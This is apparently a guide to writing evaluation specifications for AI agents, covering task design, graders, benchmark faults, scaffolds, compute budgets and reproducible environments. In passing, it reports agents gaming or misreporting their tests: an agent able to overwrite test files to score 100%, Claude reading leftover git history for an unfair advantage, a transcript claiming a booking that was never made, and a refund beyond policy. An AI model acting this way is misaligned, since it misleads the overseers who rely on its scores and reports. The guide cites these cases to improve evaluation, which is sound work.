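# Specifying evaluation tasks, authority limits and release criteria for AI systems

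## What is an evaluation specification, and what is it for?

An evaluation specification is a written plan for testing an AI system. The people responsible for the system agree on the plan before the test begins. It sets out what the system must do, in what environment and with which permissions, how its work will be judged a pass or a fail, how many attempts it gets, and which results would allow, restrict or block its release. The same kind of plan works for an ordinary product, such as a customer-service agent, and for a frontier model (one of the most capable models of its time) that its developer tests for dangerous abilities. Parts of the plan have other names, including "evaluation protocol" and "preregistration".

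Suppose an airline uses an AI agent to deal with customers. An agent is a language model with tools that let it take actions, in this case looking up bookings, changing flights and paying refunds. A newer model has come out, and the team must decide whether to replace the current agent with one built on it. They run each version once on the same 100 test requests. The current version handles 88 correctly and the new one handles 91. The new version succeeds on seven requests that the current one fails, but fails on four that the current one handles correctly. In one of those four, it pays a refund larger than the airline's policy allows.

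The scores alone don't show whether the team should switch to the new version. The three-point difference may be luck, since agents behave differently from run to run and nobody decided how many runs would be enough. Nobody decided whether seven gains outweigh four losses, either. The oversized refund might disqualify the new version outright, or it might count as one failure among nine. And if the new version had twice as long to work on each request, the extra time may explain the difference in scores.

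All these questions have reasonable answers, but the team now knows which answer favours which version, so anyone who wants to release the new one can find a respectable reason for every choice. Researchers in other fields deal with this by preregistration, agreeing on aims and methods before collecting data. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models*, a guide from a group of government institutes called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (hereafter the Network), describes preregistration as best practice for AI too. In the Network's demanding version, evaluators review and approve the experiments, and even draft reports of the results, before they start setting up the model.

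A specification also saves time. *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide by engineers at Anthropic, describes teams "flying blind" when users complain that an agent feels worse after a change. It says that when a stronger model appears, these teams face weeks of testing, while competitors with a working set of tests can upgrade in days. The guide draws on Anthropic's experience with its own products and customers and gives no measurements, so the size of the gain is uncertain. But it is easy to check that two engineers who read the same product description can come away with different ideas of how the agent should handle an unusual request. Writing the test forces them to pick one, which is part of how a specification saves time.

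An evaluation specification does not have to be elaborate. Anthropic acknowledges that a team can get surprisingly far at first with manual testing and intuition, and suggests starting with 20 to 50 simple tests drawn from real failures.

### The basic terms

A task is a single test with defined inputs and success criteria. For the airline, one task might consist of a customer's request to move from a Tuesday flight to a Thursday one, the customer's booking, the fare rules and a statement of what must be true once the agent has finished. A suite is a set of tasks that together measure one capability or behaviour, such as handling refunds. Each attempt at a task is a trial.

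Every trial produces a transcript, which is the full record of messages, tool calls and results, and an outcome, which is the state of the environment when the trial ends. The two can conflict. Anthropic gives the example of a flight-booking agent whose transcript ends with "Your flight has been booked" although the database contains no reservation. A team that checked only the closing message would wrongly record a success. Checking only the outcome can also miss failures. A correct refund in the database does not show that the agent verified the customer's identity before paying, so someone has to check the transcript for that.

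A grader is the code, model or person that scores a transcript or an outcome. A task can have several graders. In a refund task, for example, a few lines of code can confirm the amount in the database, and a second language model can judge whether the agent explained the decision clearly.

It is easy to confuse the harness with the scaffold. The harness belongs to the test: it sets up tasks, runs trials, records them and applies the graders. The scaffold belongs to the product, and is the software around the model that carries out its tool calls and so lets it act as an agent. (Anthropic also uses the name "agent harness" for the scaffold, which does not help.)

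The system under test is the exact combination of model, scaffold, tools, settings and safeguards that a team evaluates. The same model with a different refund tool is a different system, and may fail where the first one passed. Singapore AISI's *How should evaluators test AI systems (as opposed to models)?* (2026) points out that much evaluation research has looked at models alone, though people use AI through applications built on them. The UK's AI Security Institute reported a consensus within the Network that evaluators should test whole systems, but said that how to do so remains an open question.

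Organisations use different terms for the same things. The Network calls a task a "test item" and a set of tasks an "evaluation", and notes that others call the set a "benchmark" and use "evaluation" only for the whole activity. A specification that several organisations will use should therefore define its terms.

### The parts of a specification

The parts depend on one another, so their order matters. The decision comes first because, according to the Network, the purpose of an evaluation shapes every later choice. The Network gives the example of software that screens job applicants. One employer may care most about not missing strong candidates and another about filtering out weak ones, so the same program, making the same mistakes, could pass the first employer's test and fail the second's.

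| Part | In the airline's case | What goes wrong without it |
|---|---|---|
| 1. The decision, and the claim it rests on | Replace the current agent for all customers, on the claim that the new one handles routine requests no worse and keeps to the refund policy | The team measures whatever is easy to measure and argues afterwards about what the number means. |
| 2. Tasks | Requests taken from real support tickets, each with its success criteria | The score mixes several people's ideas of a correct answer. |
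| 3. Environment and system configuration | A copy of the booking database, fresh for each trial; named versions of the model, instructions and tools | A difference in score may come from leftover data or a longer time limit and have nothing to do with the new version. |
| 4. Permitted actions | Refunds up to a stated amount; no messages to real customers | Nobody can tell a clever solution from a violation, and the test itself may do damage. |
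| 5. Graders | Code that checks the database, a model that judges the explanation, a person who reviews a sample | A confident closing message can count as a finished job. |
| 6. Trials and analysis | The number of trials per task and the method for comparing the two versions | A lucky run looks like an improvement. |
| 7. Release criteria | The largest loss on routine requests that the airline will accept; any unauthorised refund blocks release | The people who want to release the new version choose the bar after seeing its score. |
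| 8. Rules for changes | Who may correct a faulty task, and a duty to run both versions again afterwards | A broken task stays in the score, or the team quietly drops the tasks that the new version failed. |

The last row allows for amendments, even though the plan is meant to settle things in advance, because tests contain mistakes and omissions that only a run reveals. Anthropic reports such a case from τ2-bench, a public benchmark that simulates conversations between customers and service agents. The model Claude Opus 4.5 solved a flight-booking problem by finding a loophole in the airline's policy. It failed the test as written, though in Anthropic's view it had found a better solution for the customer. A team needs some way to amend its tests so that it doesn't have to hold such a result against the model, but amendments need limits because otherwise the team could excuse almost anything.

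Anthropic's verdict is also debatable, because an airline might well regard the use of a loophole in its own policy as behaviour it wants to prevent. Whether the trial succeeded depends on what the agent was permitted to do, which is a reason to write down the permitted actions before designing a grader.

The Network recommends numbering versions of an evaluation the way software developers number releases. A change in the first number marks a significant redesign, a change in the second an addition or adjustment, and a change in the third a bug fix. Anyone who later finds scores of 91 and 88 side by side can then trace the 91 to the exact version of the test that produced it and check whether the 88 came from the same version.

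### Capability evaluations and regression evaluations

An agent's total score on the airline's 100 requests can also rise while it gets worse at routine ones. Suppose 80 of the requests are routine jobs that the current version always gets right, and the other 20 are hard ones, such as rebuilding a trip with several connections after a cancelled flight. The current version gets 80 routine requests and 8 hard ones right, for a total of 88. The new version gets 76 routine requests and 15 hard ones right, for a total of 91. It is much better at hard requests, which may be rare, but it now fails some requests that customers make every day.

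The airline's hard requests form a capability evaluation, which tests what a system can do. Anthropic advises starting such an evaluation with a low pass rate, on tasks the agent struggles with, because a suite the agent already passes can't show improvement. The routine requests form a regression evaluation, which tests whether a new version still does what the old one did. Its pass rate should be close to 100%, and any decline is a sign that something has broken. A score of 40% would be an ordinary starting point for the hard requests but an emergency for the routine ones, so a specification should report the two separately and give each its own criterion.

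Tasks move from the first group to the second as the agent improves. When the team first writes the multi-connection tasks, the agent fails most of them, and the team uses the failures to improve the agent's instructions and tools. Eventually the agent passes nearly every time. The tasks can then no longer measure progress, but customers have come to rely on the ability, so losing it would matter. Anthropic says that such tasks "graduate" into the regression suite, which the team runs continuously. It doesn't specify a pass rate for moving a task, so each team has to choose one, and a single good run is weak evidence that a task is ready.

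A near-perfect score on graduated tasks may overstate how well the agent would do on similar requests it has not seen, because the team has spent weeks adjusting it until it passed these particular tasks. The Network warns more generally that evaluators should tune prompts or settings on different items from the ones they use for final results. Graduated tasks can still help detect a loss of performance, but they are weak evidence for a claim about multi-connection trips in general.

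Some regression tests require a near-perfect score, but El Filali and Bedar (2026), in *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation*, look for a drop from the previous score, whatever that score was. An example is a model that suddenly drops 20 points on a general-knowledge benchmark after a change in its training data. This approach suits developers who are training a model and expect it to get many questions wrong. For a deployed agent, requiring a near-perfect score seems more useful, since even one failure on a job that has always worked is worth investigating.

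### Where current practice is written down

Two public documents cover much of this subject. The first is NIST AI 800-2, which the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) released as a draft on 30 January 2026. The accompanying notice, *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, lists three stages: defining objectives and selecting benchmarks, implementing and running the evaluation, and analysing and reporting the results. A glossary follows. The draft is voluntary guidance for technical staff at organisations that develop, deploy or independently test AI, and it applies to agents as well as standalone language models. NIST acknowledges that automated benchmarks cannot meet every evaluation objective.

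Comments closed on 31 March 2026, and no final version seems to have followed. A news list from the responsible NIST centre showed none in early December, and the Network's guide still links to the January draft, though neither is conclusive. NIST has meanwhile issued drafts on related subjects. *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026) sets out a four-stage method for organisations that want to build assessments around their own goals. On 24 November, NIST opened a draft of *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) for comment. Uplift studies measure how far AI improves a person's ability to do a task.

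The second document is the Network's guide, which its members completed in July 2026. According to the AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), the Network brings together institutes from nine countries and the European Union, and this is its first best-practice document. The guide builds on NIST's draft but is written for outside evaluators who run existing tests. It covers setting objectives, choosing tests, designing the protocol, writing the code, running the evaluation and debugging. It pays particular attention to elicitation, which means bringing out the performance a model is capable of. It leaves out how to build an evaluation, how to interpret results, and tests of agents, for which it refers readers to NIST's draft and other works. The airline's team would find good advice in it on prompts, records and version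 numbers, but little on whether to switch.

NIST's three stages also end with the report. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) proposes adding thresholds for AI, similar to the reliability targets that aircraft systems must meet before they enter service. It says these would tie evaluation more closely to governance. The Box Commons, a small organisation that favours formal credentials for AI agents, objects in its *Comment on NIST AI 800-2* (2026) that the draft treats evaluation as a single event and gives no guidance on what should trigger a new one.

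Legislators have left the same gap. El Filali and Bedar observe that the EU's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk (broadly, the most capable ones) to evaluate them using standardised, state-of-the-art protocols, but doesn't define those protocols. They find this understandable, because detailed rules would soon be out of date. But they also argue that because test results directly govern deployment and rollback, auditors should be able to inspect the test suites, thresholds and grading logic as evidence.

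The link from result to decision is most explicit in frontier developers' safety frameworks. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025) explains that a developer names in advance the capabilities that would pose intolerable risks without sufficient safeguards, such as the ability to help people with basic technical training make and use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The developer then tests for those capabilities and uses the findings to help decide what to do next. These thresholds don't help an airline with a customer-service agent, so the airline has to write its own release criteria.

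## How is a task defined so that passing it means something?

Suppose the airline requires the new agent to handle refunds at least as well as the current one. The team cannot observe how well an agent handles refunds in general, so it has to infer this from what the agent does in particular conversations. Psychologists face the same difficulty with traits such as personality. A construct is their term for something they want to measure but cannot observe directly, and construct validity is the degree to which a score gives evidence about it.

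In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) had 29 experts review 445 language-model benchmarks. Almost all the benchmarks had a weakness somewhere between the construct (what the benchmark is meant to measure) and the final claim. Repeating the test doesn't fix this kind of weakness. For example, an agent may pass all 91 refund tasks on every run because they all involve the same simple fare.

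### From a claim to a set of tasks

The team first needs an operational definition, which is a description of what someone would have to observe to conclude that the agent handled a refund well. For example, the agent must check the customer's identity, pay exactly what the fare rules allow, even if that is nothing, and tell the customer why. Writing this down shows that the construct has several parts. Bean and colleagues found that 61% of benchmarks measured composite constructs like this one, and they recommend measuring each part separately. For the airline, separate scores would expose an agent that always pays the right amount but sometimes pays the wrong person.

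A task definition can look precise and still leave it unclear what a pass measures. *What Makes an Evaluation Useful?* (Gekker, Segal and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a test for vulnerability research, the skill of finding security weaknesses in software. The model receives code that contains a weakness, and passes if it uses the weakness to extract a hidden piece of text. If the weakness was in the model's training data, the model may remember it. If it wasn't but is documented online, a model with internet access can look it up. Cutting off internet access prevents this but makes the test less realistic, because real attackers have it. A specification should state which of these versions the team has chosen.

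The next step is to choose the sampling frame, the list or rule that determines which situations could become tasks. The airline might use every refund request that reached its support desk in the past year. It can draw tasks from that list at random, or it can use stratified sampling, which means dividing the requests into groups and drawing from each to ensure that rare but expensive cases appear.

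Stratified sampling changes what the total score means. Suppose medical cancellations make up 2% of real requests but 20 of the 100 tasks, and the agent passes 76 of the 80 ordinary tasks and 12 of the 20 medical ones. Its raw score of 88% is useful, but it doesn't estimate how often the agent would succeed with real customers. For that, the team has to weight each group by its share of real requests, which gives 0.98 × 95% + 0.02 × 60%, or about 94%.

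Many benchmark developers don't use a sampling frame. Bean and colleagues found that 12% of benchmarks relied entirely on data that was easy to get, and that only 17% drew any tasks at random. Convenient data can carry a bias that is hard to notice. The AIME, a mathematics competition for school students, bans calculators, so its questions use numbers that are manageable by hand. A model's AIME score is therefore a poor guide to how well it handles large numbers.

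METR, which evaluates AI models, met a related problem when it expanded its suite from 170 tasks to 228 for *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026). It uses the suite to estimate each model's "time horizon", the length of task, measured in human working time, that the model would complete half the time. The estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55% and the estimate for one version of GPT-4 fell by 57%, although neither model had changed. METR attributes the shifts mainly to the new mix of tasks and to random noise. It had no rigid rule for selecting tasks, and thinks the new ones probably come from a slightly different range of difficulty. Most new estimates fell within the old margins of error, so the shifts don't discredit the earlier work, but METR concluded that it needed to define the distribution of tasks it wants to measure.

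Every sampling frame omits some cases. A year of support tickets, for example, omits customers who gave up before writing in and requests about fares the airline has only just introduced. Bean and colleagues advise developers to state what they excluded along with the definition. The airline's claim might then narrow to "refund requests by chat, in English, under last year's fares", which is less impressive but lets a manager check whether it covers the planned release.

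The team can also compare the suite with other evidence. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) applies two criteria that Cronbach and Meehl proposed for psychological tests in 1955. Measures of the same construct should rise and fall together (convergent validity), and they should be distinguishable from measures of other constructs (discriminant validity). If versions of the agent with higher refund scores also receive fewer complaints about refunds, that supports the suite. If the refund score tracks the score for seat changes just as closely, the suite may be measuring something more general, such as how well the agent follows instructions.

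### What to write down for each task

For a single refund task, the airline's record might look like this.

| Field | Example |
|---|---|
| Starting state | A $240 ticket in the booking database, paid by card, for a flight in three days; no earlier refund |
| Instructions | The agent's usual instructions and the refund policy: cancelling costs $40, unless the customer accepts a voucher for the full price |
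| Inputs | A first message demanding the full $240 back, and the details that a simulated customer gives if the agent asks |
| Success criteria | The database shows a cancelled booking and one refund of $200 to the original card; the transcript shows an identity check before the payment |
| Reference solution | A complete set of messages and actions that meets the criteria |
| Expected difficulty | Four minutes for an experienced support clerk |
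| Known alternative solutions | A $240 voucher, if the customer agrees |

The last row shows a mistake in the fourth. The policy allows a voucher, but an agent that issued one would fail. The team must either widen the success criteria or have the simulated customer refuse vouchers. Anthropic reports that agents regularly find valid approaches that a test's designers did not anticipate, so a team should expect to add to this row as it reads transcripts.

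Teams are most likely to guess the expected difficulty field. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes a more careful method. METR pays skilled people to attempt most of its tasks, generally with the same instructions and tools as the agent, and takes the geometric mean of the successful times, which a single very slow attempt distorts less than it would an ordinary average. METR thinks these times are probably too long because the people lack the background of someone who does the job every day. The method is also expensive, and METR had timed people on only 5 of the 31 tasks in its enlarged suite that it expected to take eight hours or more. An airline can instead take handling times from its own support records.

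Comparing an agent's results with how hard each task was expected to be helps developers find broken tasks. Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, advise developers to look for odd patterns in a pilot run. Easy tasks that an agent consistently fails may be impossible, and an agent that succeeds only on hard tasks may have found a shortcut.

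A task's difficulty should also come from the work itself. METR's *Desiderata*, a guide for people who write tasks, warns against confusing set-ups and answers an agent could guess. If the airline only asks whether a ticket is refundable, an agent that picks yes or no at random will pass about half the tasks. Asking for the exact refund amount makes a guess much less likely to succeed.

### Checking a task before using it

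Anthropic describes a good task as one where two experts in the field would independently reach the same verdict on whether an agent passed. The airline could give two senior clerks the same transcripts and ask them to mark each one without conferring. If they disagree about the voucher, the policy or the task needs clearer wording. Anthropic also suggests asking whether the experts could pass the task themselves.

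A task's instructions must give the agent enough information to satisfy everything the grader checks, though the agent doesn't need to see the grader. Anthropic describes a failure to do this in Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of technical tasks that agents carry out on the command line. If a task asks for a script without saying where to save it, and the tests look in one particular place, an agent can write a correct script and still fail.

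A reference solution is a known working answer. If it passes the graders, the task is solvable and the graders accept at least one correct answer, but they may still reject other correct answers or accept wrong ones. If a task has no reference solution, repeated failures are a warning. Anthropic says that when a frontier model fails every trial out of many, such as 100, the usual cause is a broken task.

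The suite also needs cases in which the tested behaviour should not occur. If every refund task ends in a payment, an agent that pays everyone will score very well. When Anthropic built tests for web search in its Claude app, it included questions that call for a search, such as the weather, and questions that the model should answer from memory, such as who founded Apple. The team revised both the prompts and the tests many times before it reached a reasonable balance. For the airline, such cases would include customers who insist on, or even plead for, refunds that the rules don't allow.

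### How much faulty tasks have changed results

The most dramatic example is CORE-Bench, which tests whether agents can reproduce the results of scientific papers from the papers' code and data. Claude Opus 4.5 first scored 42% and later 95%. Anthropic presents this mainly as a case of bad grading, in which one grader rejected "96.12" because it expected "96.124991…". *CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)*, a December 2025 post by the benchmark's developers, separates the causes. Moving the model from the developers' standard scaffold to Anthropic's Claude Code raised the score from 42% to 78%, and repairing the tasks raised it to 95%. Faulty tasks therefore account for about a third of the gain.

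The developers had tried to allow for small variations. They ran each task three times by hand and accepted any answer within a range calculated from the three results. When all three runs gave the same number, the range left no room for rounding differences. Other tasks had more than one reasonable interpretation. The developers marked eight of the model's answers as correct after checking them by hand, and removed a ninth task because a dataset it needed was no longer online. They had missed these faults partly because the best agents scored only about 20% when the developers built the benchmark, and few agents got far enough to give a correct answer that the grader would reject.

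Anthropic also reports that several of METR's tasks told agents to reach a stated score, while the grader passed only those that exceeded it. Models that followed the instruction, including Claude, scored worse than models that ignored it. A fault like this can change which model scores higher, so it is worse for a team choosing between two versions than an error that lowers both scores equally. Anthropic has an interest in reporting the fault because it hurt its own model's score, but METR also reports faulty tasks in its account of its enlarged suite. It removed 15 tasks and changed the definitions of 40, generally because a description was confusing, the task was easy to exploit or the scoring contained errors.

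The largest audits concern SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real problems from open-source Python projects. The agent writes a change to the code, and hidden tests determine whether it passes. For OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), published in February, at least six engineers examined each of 138 problems that the company's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. OpenAI concluded that 59.4% of them had serious faults:

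- In 35.5% of the audited problems, the tests demanded particular details of implementation. One problem required a function named "get_annotation", a name that appears nowhere in the problem description.
- In 18.8%, the tests checked for features that the description never mentioned. One description covered a single bug, but the tests came from a code change that fixed three.
- The other 5.1% had miscellaneous faults.

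OpenAI chose problems that a strong model found hard, so the 59.4% doesn't apply to the whole benchmark. It still represents 82 problems, or about 16% of the 500. If no model could solve any of them, the highest possible score would be about 84%. The best score at the time was 80.9%, so on that assumption the test itself accounted for about 16 of the 19 points the best model missed.

GPT-5.2 solved 31 of these problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one case, its reasoning showed that it remembered a parameter from the software's release notes that the tests required but the task description didn't mention. A task with a hidden requirement can favour a model that has seen the answer over a better one that hasn't. OpenAI stopped reporting scores on the benchmark and recommended another, SWE-Bench Pro.

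The replacement had similar faults. In OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, an automated review marked 200 of the replacement's 731 public tasks as broken, and human engineers marked 249. OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken and withdrew its recommendation. Models already passed 80.3% of the tasks, more than the roughly 70% that weren't broken, so they must have passed some broken ones too. Some tests were so weak that incomplete solutions could pass.

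These cases show the limits of the checks above. Three experts had independently reviewed each problem in SWE-bench Verified before its release in 2024, and each problem had a reference solution, the change that human developers had made. The reference solutions could not expose overly strict tests, because the tests had been written to fit them. A team therefore also needs to read the failures of capable agents, and to do so again when a stronger model arrives.

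### The Agentic Benchmark Checklist

Zhu and colleagues turned such lessons into a checklist of 43 items, based on two conditions. Task validity means that an agent can succeed at a task if and only if it has the capability the task is meant to test. Outcome validity means that the grader reports a success if and only if the agent succeeded. A score is evidence of a capability only when both conditions hold.

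Ten items concern task validity, including verifying that each task is solvable, keeping the agent away from the answers, and providing an "oracle solver", a program that completes the tasks automatically. Twenty concern outcome validity and depend on the grading method. For instance, a grader that searches for the right words must account for a "not" in front of them, and a grader that inspects a database should also check records that the agent had no reason to touch. The remaining 13 items concern reporting.

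The researchers applied the checklist to ten popular benchmarks. Seven had faults in task validity, seven in outcome validity, and all ten had gaps in their reporting. The researchers also measured the resulting error for some of the ten and for CVE-Bench, a benchmark they revised with the checklist.

| Benchmark | Fault | Measured error |
|---|---|---|
| τ-bench, airline tasks | An impossible request counts as handled if the database stays unchanged | An agent that does nothing scores 38% |
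| SWE-Lancer, freelance programming | The agent can overwrite the test files | An agent can score 100% without solving anything |
| KernelBench, code for graphics chips | The tests vary the numbers but never the shape or memory layout of the data | Correctness overstated by about 31 percentage points |
| WebArena, using websites | Loose text matching, and a model as grader whose accuracy nobody had checked | Performance overstated by 1.4–5.2% |
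| OSWorld, browser tasks | 13 of 46 tasks broke when websites changed | One agent understated by 28 percentage points |
| CVE-Bench, attacking web applications | The grader looked for a command in a log without checking that it had run | Performance overstated by about 33 percentage points |

The KernelBench figure comes from re-examining code that an AI system had produced. The SWE-Lancer figure shows what an agent could do by cheating, and doesn't mean that any published score was false. The project's public repository, UIUC Kang Lab's *Agentic Benchmark Checklist*, now includes fixes for the τ-bench and OSWorld faults.

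The τ-bench case is the most useful for an airline. The benchmark sensibly included requests that the agent should refuse, such as changes to a non-refundable ticket, but it defined success on them as leaving the database unchanged. As a result, a do-nothing agent beat one built on GPT-4o, which scored 35%. Zhu and colleagues call this a failure of task validity in one place and list it under outcome validity in another, so the two categories are less distinct than their definitions suggest. The airline can avoid the problem by requiring the agent to tell the customer why it is refusing, and can easily detect it by running a do-nothing agent through the suite.

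### Do checkable tasks drift away from real work?

Most of this advice favours clear instructions and answers that a program can verify, but much real work has neither. Bean and colleagues found complete real-world tasks in fewer than 10% of the benchmarks they reviewed. METR acknowledges that its tasks are "cleaner" than most paid work.

Code can pass a project's tests without being ready to use. In METR's *Research Update* (2025), an agent built on Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted 18 tasks from two large open-source projects. It passed the projects' own tests in 38% of its attempts, but none of the 15 submissions METR reviewed was ready to merge. Even the four that had passed the tests lacked things such as documentation or adequate tests of their own, and METR estimated that they needed an average of 26 more minutes of work each. The sample was small, the model is now old, and large projects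 have unusually strict standards.

METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), a later study with more data, concludes that maintainers would reject roughly half of the solutions that passed the automatic tests. The agents dated from mid-2024 to late 2025 and, unlike human contributors, had no chance to respond to feedback, so the result doesn't establish a lasting limit on what agents can do. The maintainers were judging whether they wanted the code in their project, and passing the tests can be weak evidence of that even when it is good evidence that the code works.

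One response is to accept work that is hard to grade, as the research group Epoch AI urges. *Open-world evaluations for measuring frontier AI capabilities* introduces CRUX, a project in which 17 researchers give agents long, messy, real tasks and study a small number of attempts in detail. This can reveal problems that nobody thought to write a test for. But an airline can't learn from a handful of attempts whether a new version is three points worse, and judgments of messy work are less consistent. METR, for example, had to adjust its results for noise in the maintainers' decisions.

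Other developers keep a fixed set of tasks but define success more broadly. Cognition's *Introducing FrontierCode* describes a coding benchmark in which the maintainers of open-source projects write the tasks and say what they would merge. The graders combine tests with written scoring guides. Cognition says this produces 81% fewer false passes than SWE-Bench Pro, but each task took a maintainer more than 40 hours. OpenAI's GDPval has professionals write the tasks and trained reviewers judge the whole result. OpenAI calls this approach resource-intensive.

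Refunds are easier to check automatically than most work because the policy fixes the amount. A reply to a complaint from a family stranded overnight is harder to check this way. The airline could run its automatic suite after every change and, before a release, have support staff read a few dozen complete conversations and say which ones they would have been unhappy to send. If they object to many conversations that passed the automatic checks, the operational definition probably omits something that matters to customers.

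## What must be fixed about the environment and the system under test?

Even when the refund tasks are well defined, a score depends on the whole system under test and the environment it ran in, so a specification has to describe both in enough detail for someone else to rebuild them.

Researchers disagree about how much the scaffold (often called the "harness") matters. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* that on long tasks it often matters more than the choice among leading models. They cite SWE-Bench Pro, where Claude Opus 4.5 scored 45.9% in a standard scaffold and 55.4% in Claude Code. The six leading models were only 4.9 points apart in the standard scaffold.

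Most scaffold comparisons run each combination of model and scaffold only once, even though agents vary from run to run. In *What Does a Harness Buy?*, Liu and Han (2026) ran seven models in three widely used coding scaffolds, then repeated many of the runs unchanged as a control. On the 45 hardest tasks, switching scaffolds changed the outcome of a median 13% of tasks, and so did rerunning the same scaffold. On a larger set of 445 tasks, they could rule out a difference of more than 5 points between scaffolds in eight of twelve comparisons.

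*SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026) reports a similar result from three models in three scaffolds on 642 tasks. The choice of model explained 2.7% of the variation in whether a trial succeeded, and the scaffold explained 0.3%. Zhang and colleagues had said that a finding that models mattered more than scaffolds would count against their thesis, so it looks too strong, at least for well-built scaffolds. Some of the larger published gaps may come from poor adapters between scaffold and benchmark. Liu and Han cite a study in which one scaffold scored 19.1% with a minimal adapter and 73.4% with a full one.

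There were some large exceptions to these averages, however. On the hardest tasks, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash scored 14 points higher in a scaffold called OpenCode than in the simpler mini-SWE-agent. On the larger set, Qwen3.8-27B scored 8 to 9 points lower in OpenCode than in the other two scaffolds. Many of its responses had hit a length limit, and OpenCode does not continue a response that has been cut off. A scaffold that suits the airline's current model may limit the new one's performance because of a small detail like this.

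Evidence from customer service is more limited. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) tested three models on 15 retail tasks from τ-bench. Changing only the scaffold moved GPT-4o's score by the equivalent of four tasks, but the noise in a single trial was equivalent to about two tasks.

Scaffolds have a clearer effect on cost. Liu and Han found that one model cost three to four times as much in its most expensive scaffold as in its cheapest. Spending more doesn't guarantee a better result, either. *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents* (2026) cites a case in which Claude Opus 4.5 scored 57.8% in one scaffold and 52.1% in another, and the lower-scoring one used 65 times as many input tokens. (Tokens are the fragments of text that models read and write.)

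### What to record about the system

| Setting | What to record | Why it matters |
|---|---|---|
| Model | The exact version and the company that serves it | Providers may serve the same model with a shorter memory or at lower numerical precision |
| Scaffold | The exact release | Popular coding scaffolds ship more than two releases a day |
| System prompt and tools | The full text of both | A prompt that suits one model may not suit another |
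| Sampling settings | Temperature, which controls how random the model's choice of words is, and related settings | Provider defaults may differ |
| Reasoning effort | The level chosen | More effort generally improves results and costs more |
| Budgets | Limits on tokens, time and money per trial, and on the length of each response | A system that ran out of budget can look incapable |
| Stopping rules | What ends a trial, how many answers the agent may submit, and what feedback it gets | A second try can turn a failure into a pass |
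| Safeguards | Whether they are on or off, and any attempt to get around them | A refusal can look like inability |

The most common shortcut is to write "default" in half of these rows, which is fine if the team also records what the default was on the day. The Network points out that setting the temperature to zero doesn't make runs identical, because the way the provider batches requests can still change the output. It also suggests a quick check for a badly served model, which is to run a few items and compare the results with the developer's published scores. A large gap needs an explanation before the full run.

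### How large a budget?

Evaluators usually report a score at one fixed level of compute (METR, 2026), which can badly understate what a model can do. *More compute, more capability*, from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), estimated the length of cybersecurity task that the best models could complete 80% of the time. It was roughly 2 hours with 2.5 million tokens per task and 14 hours with 50 million. The 14-hour figure is partly an extrapolation, since the longest task in the suite was 12 hours, according to an earlier AISI post.

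A fixed token budget cuts off the longest tasks first. AISI found that the number of tokens an agent needs rises roughly in line with the time a skilled person would take. A minute of human work takes an agent thousands of tokens, an hour's work takes millions, and a week's work takes billions. In the airline's case, an agent on a fixed budget could score poorly on trips with several connections even if it knew how to rebuild them.

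A larger token budget doesn't always help. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, gave six models far more tokens than usual. Raising the limit from 1 million to 10 million added an average of 11.7 points on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, but raising it from 16 million to 30 million on SWE-Bench Pro added 0.3. However, published SWE-Bench Pro tests use between about half a million and 16 million tokens, and AISI reports gains of about 25% on software tasks between 1 million and 10 million, so an evaluator at the low end of the usual range would miss those gains.

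McFadyen and colleagues also give a simple measure of whether a score is still rising when the budget runs out. If *y*(*B*) is the success rate within a budget of *B* tokens, the remaining growth is

*g* = (*y*(*B*) − *y*(*B*/2)) / log₁₀ 2,

in percentage points per tenfold increase in budget. They treat anything below 1 as weak growth. Suppose the airline's agent succeeds on 84% of requests within 100,000 tokens and 87% within 200,000. Then *g* is 3 / 0.301, or about 10, and the limit is probably too tight to show what the agent can do. The team can calculate this without a second run if it records how many tokens each trial had used when it succeeded. The measure is crude for a small suite. On 100 tasks run once, a single extra success in the second half of the budget gives a *g* of more than 3.

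Stopping rules can matter as much as the budget. McFadyen and colleagues let models submit answers repeatedly and counted a task as solved if any answer was right. This raised scores by 6.4 to 17.3 points over counting only the first submission, depending on the benchmark. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert questions, the gain was 25.2 points when the models learned whether each answer was correct and 9.3 when they didn't. Counting any correct answer is a reasonable way to measure what a model could achieve with a reliable checker. It would be a bad way to test the airline's agent, which can't keep issuing refunds until one is correct.

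### The environment as something a team can rebuild

The environment includes everything the agent can touch during a trial. For the airline, that means the booking database, the payment and email services, the customer and the date. Teams usually make this reproducible by putting the software in a container, which packages a program with the files it needs. A virtual machine also runs its own operating system. Either way, the team pins its dependencies, which means naming the exact version of every piece of software so that an update can't change the test.

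Every run needs to start with the same database contents and the same clock time. A task about "a flight in three days" breaks a week later if the booking has a fixed date but the agent sees the current date.

Payment and email services should be stand-ins that respond like the real ones but do nothing outside the test. A second language model usually plays the customer. That model is part of the environment, so the specification should include its version and instructions, because a more patient simulated customer could raise the new agent's score. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* kept the same simulated customer throughout for this reason, and disclosed that the model playing it was also one of the three under test.

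Each trial should start from a clean copy of the environment. In some internal tests, Anthropic found that Claude had gained an unfair advantage by examining the git history (the record of changes to a project's files) left over from previous trials. Leftover data can also lower scores. If earlier trials fill a shared machine's memory, several later trials may fail together, and the team could mistake one fault for many independent failures.

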